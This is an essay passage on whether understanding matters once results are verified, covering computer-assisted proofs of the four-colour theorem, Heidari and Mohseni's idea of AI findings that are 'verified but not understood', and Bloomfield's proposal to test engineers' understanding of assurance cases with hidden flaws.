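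It is hard to test whether understanding a machine is valuable in itself, because people who understand a machine can usually also predict what it will do and repair it. A better test would be a case where people are sure of the result and lack only the explanation, and some computer-made proofs come close to this.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand. The computer then showed, for each arrangement, that a smaller map would also need five colours. This contradicts the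 assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five.

Nobody could check by hand all the cases in the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying partly on a kind of experiment, with the computer as the apparatus. William Thurston, a leading geometer, interpreted the controversy differently in 1994. He thought it arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as to know that it was, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

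We can now separate these two complaints. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem in Coq, the system also used for CompCert's proof, and the computer checked every step. Tymoczko's concern about the calculation's reliability applies much less to this version. But the proof still works through hundreds of cases, so it doesn't give mathematicians a simple reason why the theorem is true, which many had hoped for.

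*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) suggests that mathematicians came to accept Appel and Haken's proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-written proof may have no strategy that any person understands.

Heidari and Mohseni report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had produced. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians still have to check the other results by understanding the argument or producing a formal version of it.

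If Lean accepts a proof and its checker works correctly, the formal statement follows from the assumptions. Someone must still check that this statement matches the result as mathematicians would ordinarily write it. In Lean's arithmetic of the natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a reader expects. But a mathematician can check the statement and its definitions without following the proof.

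Once somebody has made that check, there is little doubt that the result is correct, even if nobody can say why it is true. Heidari and Mohseni call such a finding verified but not understood. It becomes understood when scientists can explain, defend and contest it. Heidari and Mohseni propose that each paper state whether any person can explain an AI-found result, and whether the paper's own arguments depend on results that nobody understands. Researchers would first try to explain the findings that support many others, or whose failure would do the most damage.

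Mathematicians who want more than a verified result may have a practical reason, since understanding a proof lets them use its ideas to prove something else. In a thought experiment from Heidari and Mohseni's paper, an oracle answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. If the oracle were always available, nobody would need to reuse the ideas in a proof. Many people would still feel that something was missing, but anyone who doesn't share this intuition can reasonably remain unconvinced.

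Even if the intuition is right, it gives engineers little guidance on how much performance to sacrifice for understanding. People want to understand some things more than others. Mathematicians may spend years trying to find out why a theorem about prime numbers is true, while hardly anyone cares why a chip-design tool put a gate in one place rather than another.

### Delegation is not new

People have always delegated understanding. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software computes. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people stopped doing a task in the past, the knowledge usually passed to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others could question. AI, they argue, can take over a task without leaving anyone who understands it. They add that earlier tools automated single steps and left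 people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the checking.

Their history fits mathematics and software better than technology in general. Hadza bow makers, Darwin's pigeon breeders and the doctors who first prescribed aspirin had no expert who could explain everything they did. In such fields AI can't take away an understanding that nobody had, though it may discourage people from looking for one. Their point about checking is more persuasive. A breeder who knew no genetics still looked at the animals and chose which to breed. If one model writes a program and another reviews it, there may be no person judging the result.

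Perhaps AI systems could count as members of the scientific community, so that their understanding would be part of ours. Heidari and Mohseni answer that people pursue science for human ends, and that a society can't contest or correct what only machines understand. Someone who is satisfied as long as the knowledge exists somewhere may think this answer assumes what it is supposed to show. The practical side of the answer is harder to reject, because until people can confirm that AI systems are reliable and serve human aims, they need a way to check them that doesn't rely entirely on the same systems.

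Heidari and Mohseni also accept that waiting for understanding has drawbacks. They would let doctors use an AI-found treatment that had passed clinical trials while researchers tried to explain it, which is close to London's position. In exceptional emergencies, they would even let researchers hand the whole investigation to AI, provided a democratic process approved the decision and the researchers disclosed it. Explaining the results would then become a priority.

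### Testing the engineers

If engineers need to understand a system before they approve it, someone could check that they do. Engineers who build safety-critical systems often prepare an assurance case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is dependable enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, who has worked on such cases for decades, warns that software can now help produce these cases faster than people can absorb them. A reviewer may then approve a coherent document without understanding the risks it describes.

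People are also bad at judging their own understanding. Many believe they know how a complex device works until they try to explain it step by step, an effect psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Bloomfield therefore proposes assessing understanding as part of engineering decisions. Before a decision such as putting a system into service, engineers would prepare an "Understanding Basis". In it, they would explain why their understanding is sufficient for that decision, which simplifications they rely on, and what evidence might change their minds. Developers and decision makers would also write a "Personal Understanding Statement" about the system's behaviour, the evidence and the remaining doubts, and others could challenge this statement.

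Assessors could test these claims by giving reviewers a plausible argument with a hidden flaw. They could also ask reviewers to explain a formal argument coherently in ordinary language, or to defend their judgement without automated help. These tests resemble the examination that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI researchers, but Bloomfield would apply them to critical systems generally.

A few hidden flaws could be quite informative about whether a reviewer understands the case. Suppose a reviewer who understands it has a 90% chance of finding each flaw, and one who has only skimmed it has a 40% chance. With five separate flaws, the first reviewer has a 92% chance of finding at least four, and the second has a 9% chance. These percentages are only an illustration. Bloomfield describes the whole proposal as preliminary, with trials still to come. Assessors would need to find out whether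 good reviewers do so much better, and whether the exercise is worth the time.

The written statements could also become more documents that engineers ask a language model to produce. Hidden flaws and unaided questioning are harder to get around. But the proposal doesn't require engineers to understand every part of a system. They could admit that nobody knows how a car's neural network recognises pedestrians, and argue that a simple radar-controlled brake makes up for that. The people who approve the car would then have to decide whether they agreed.
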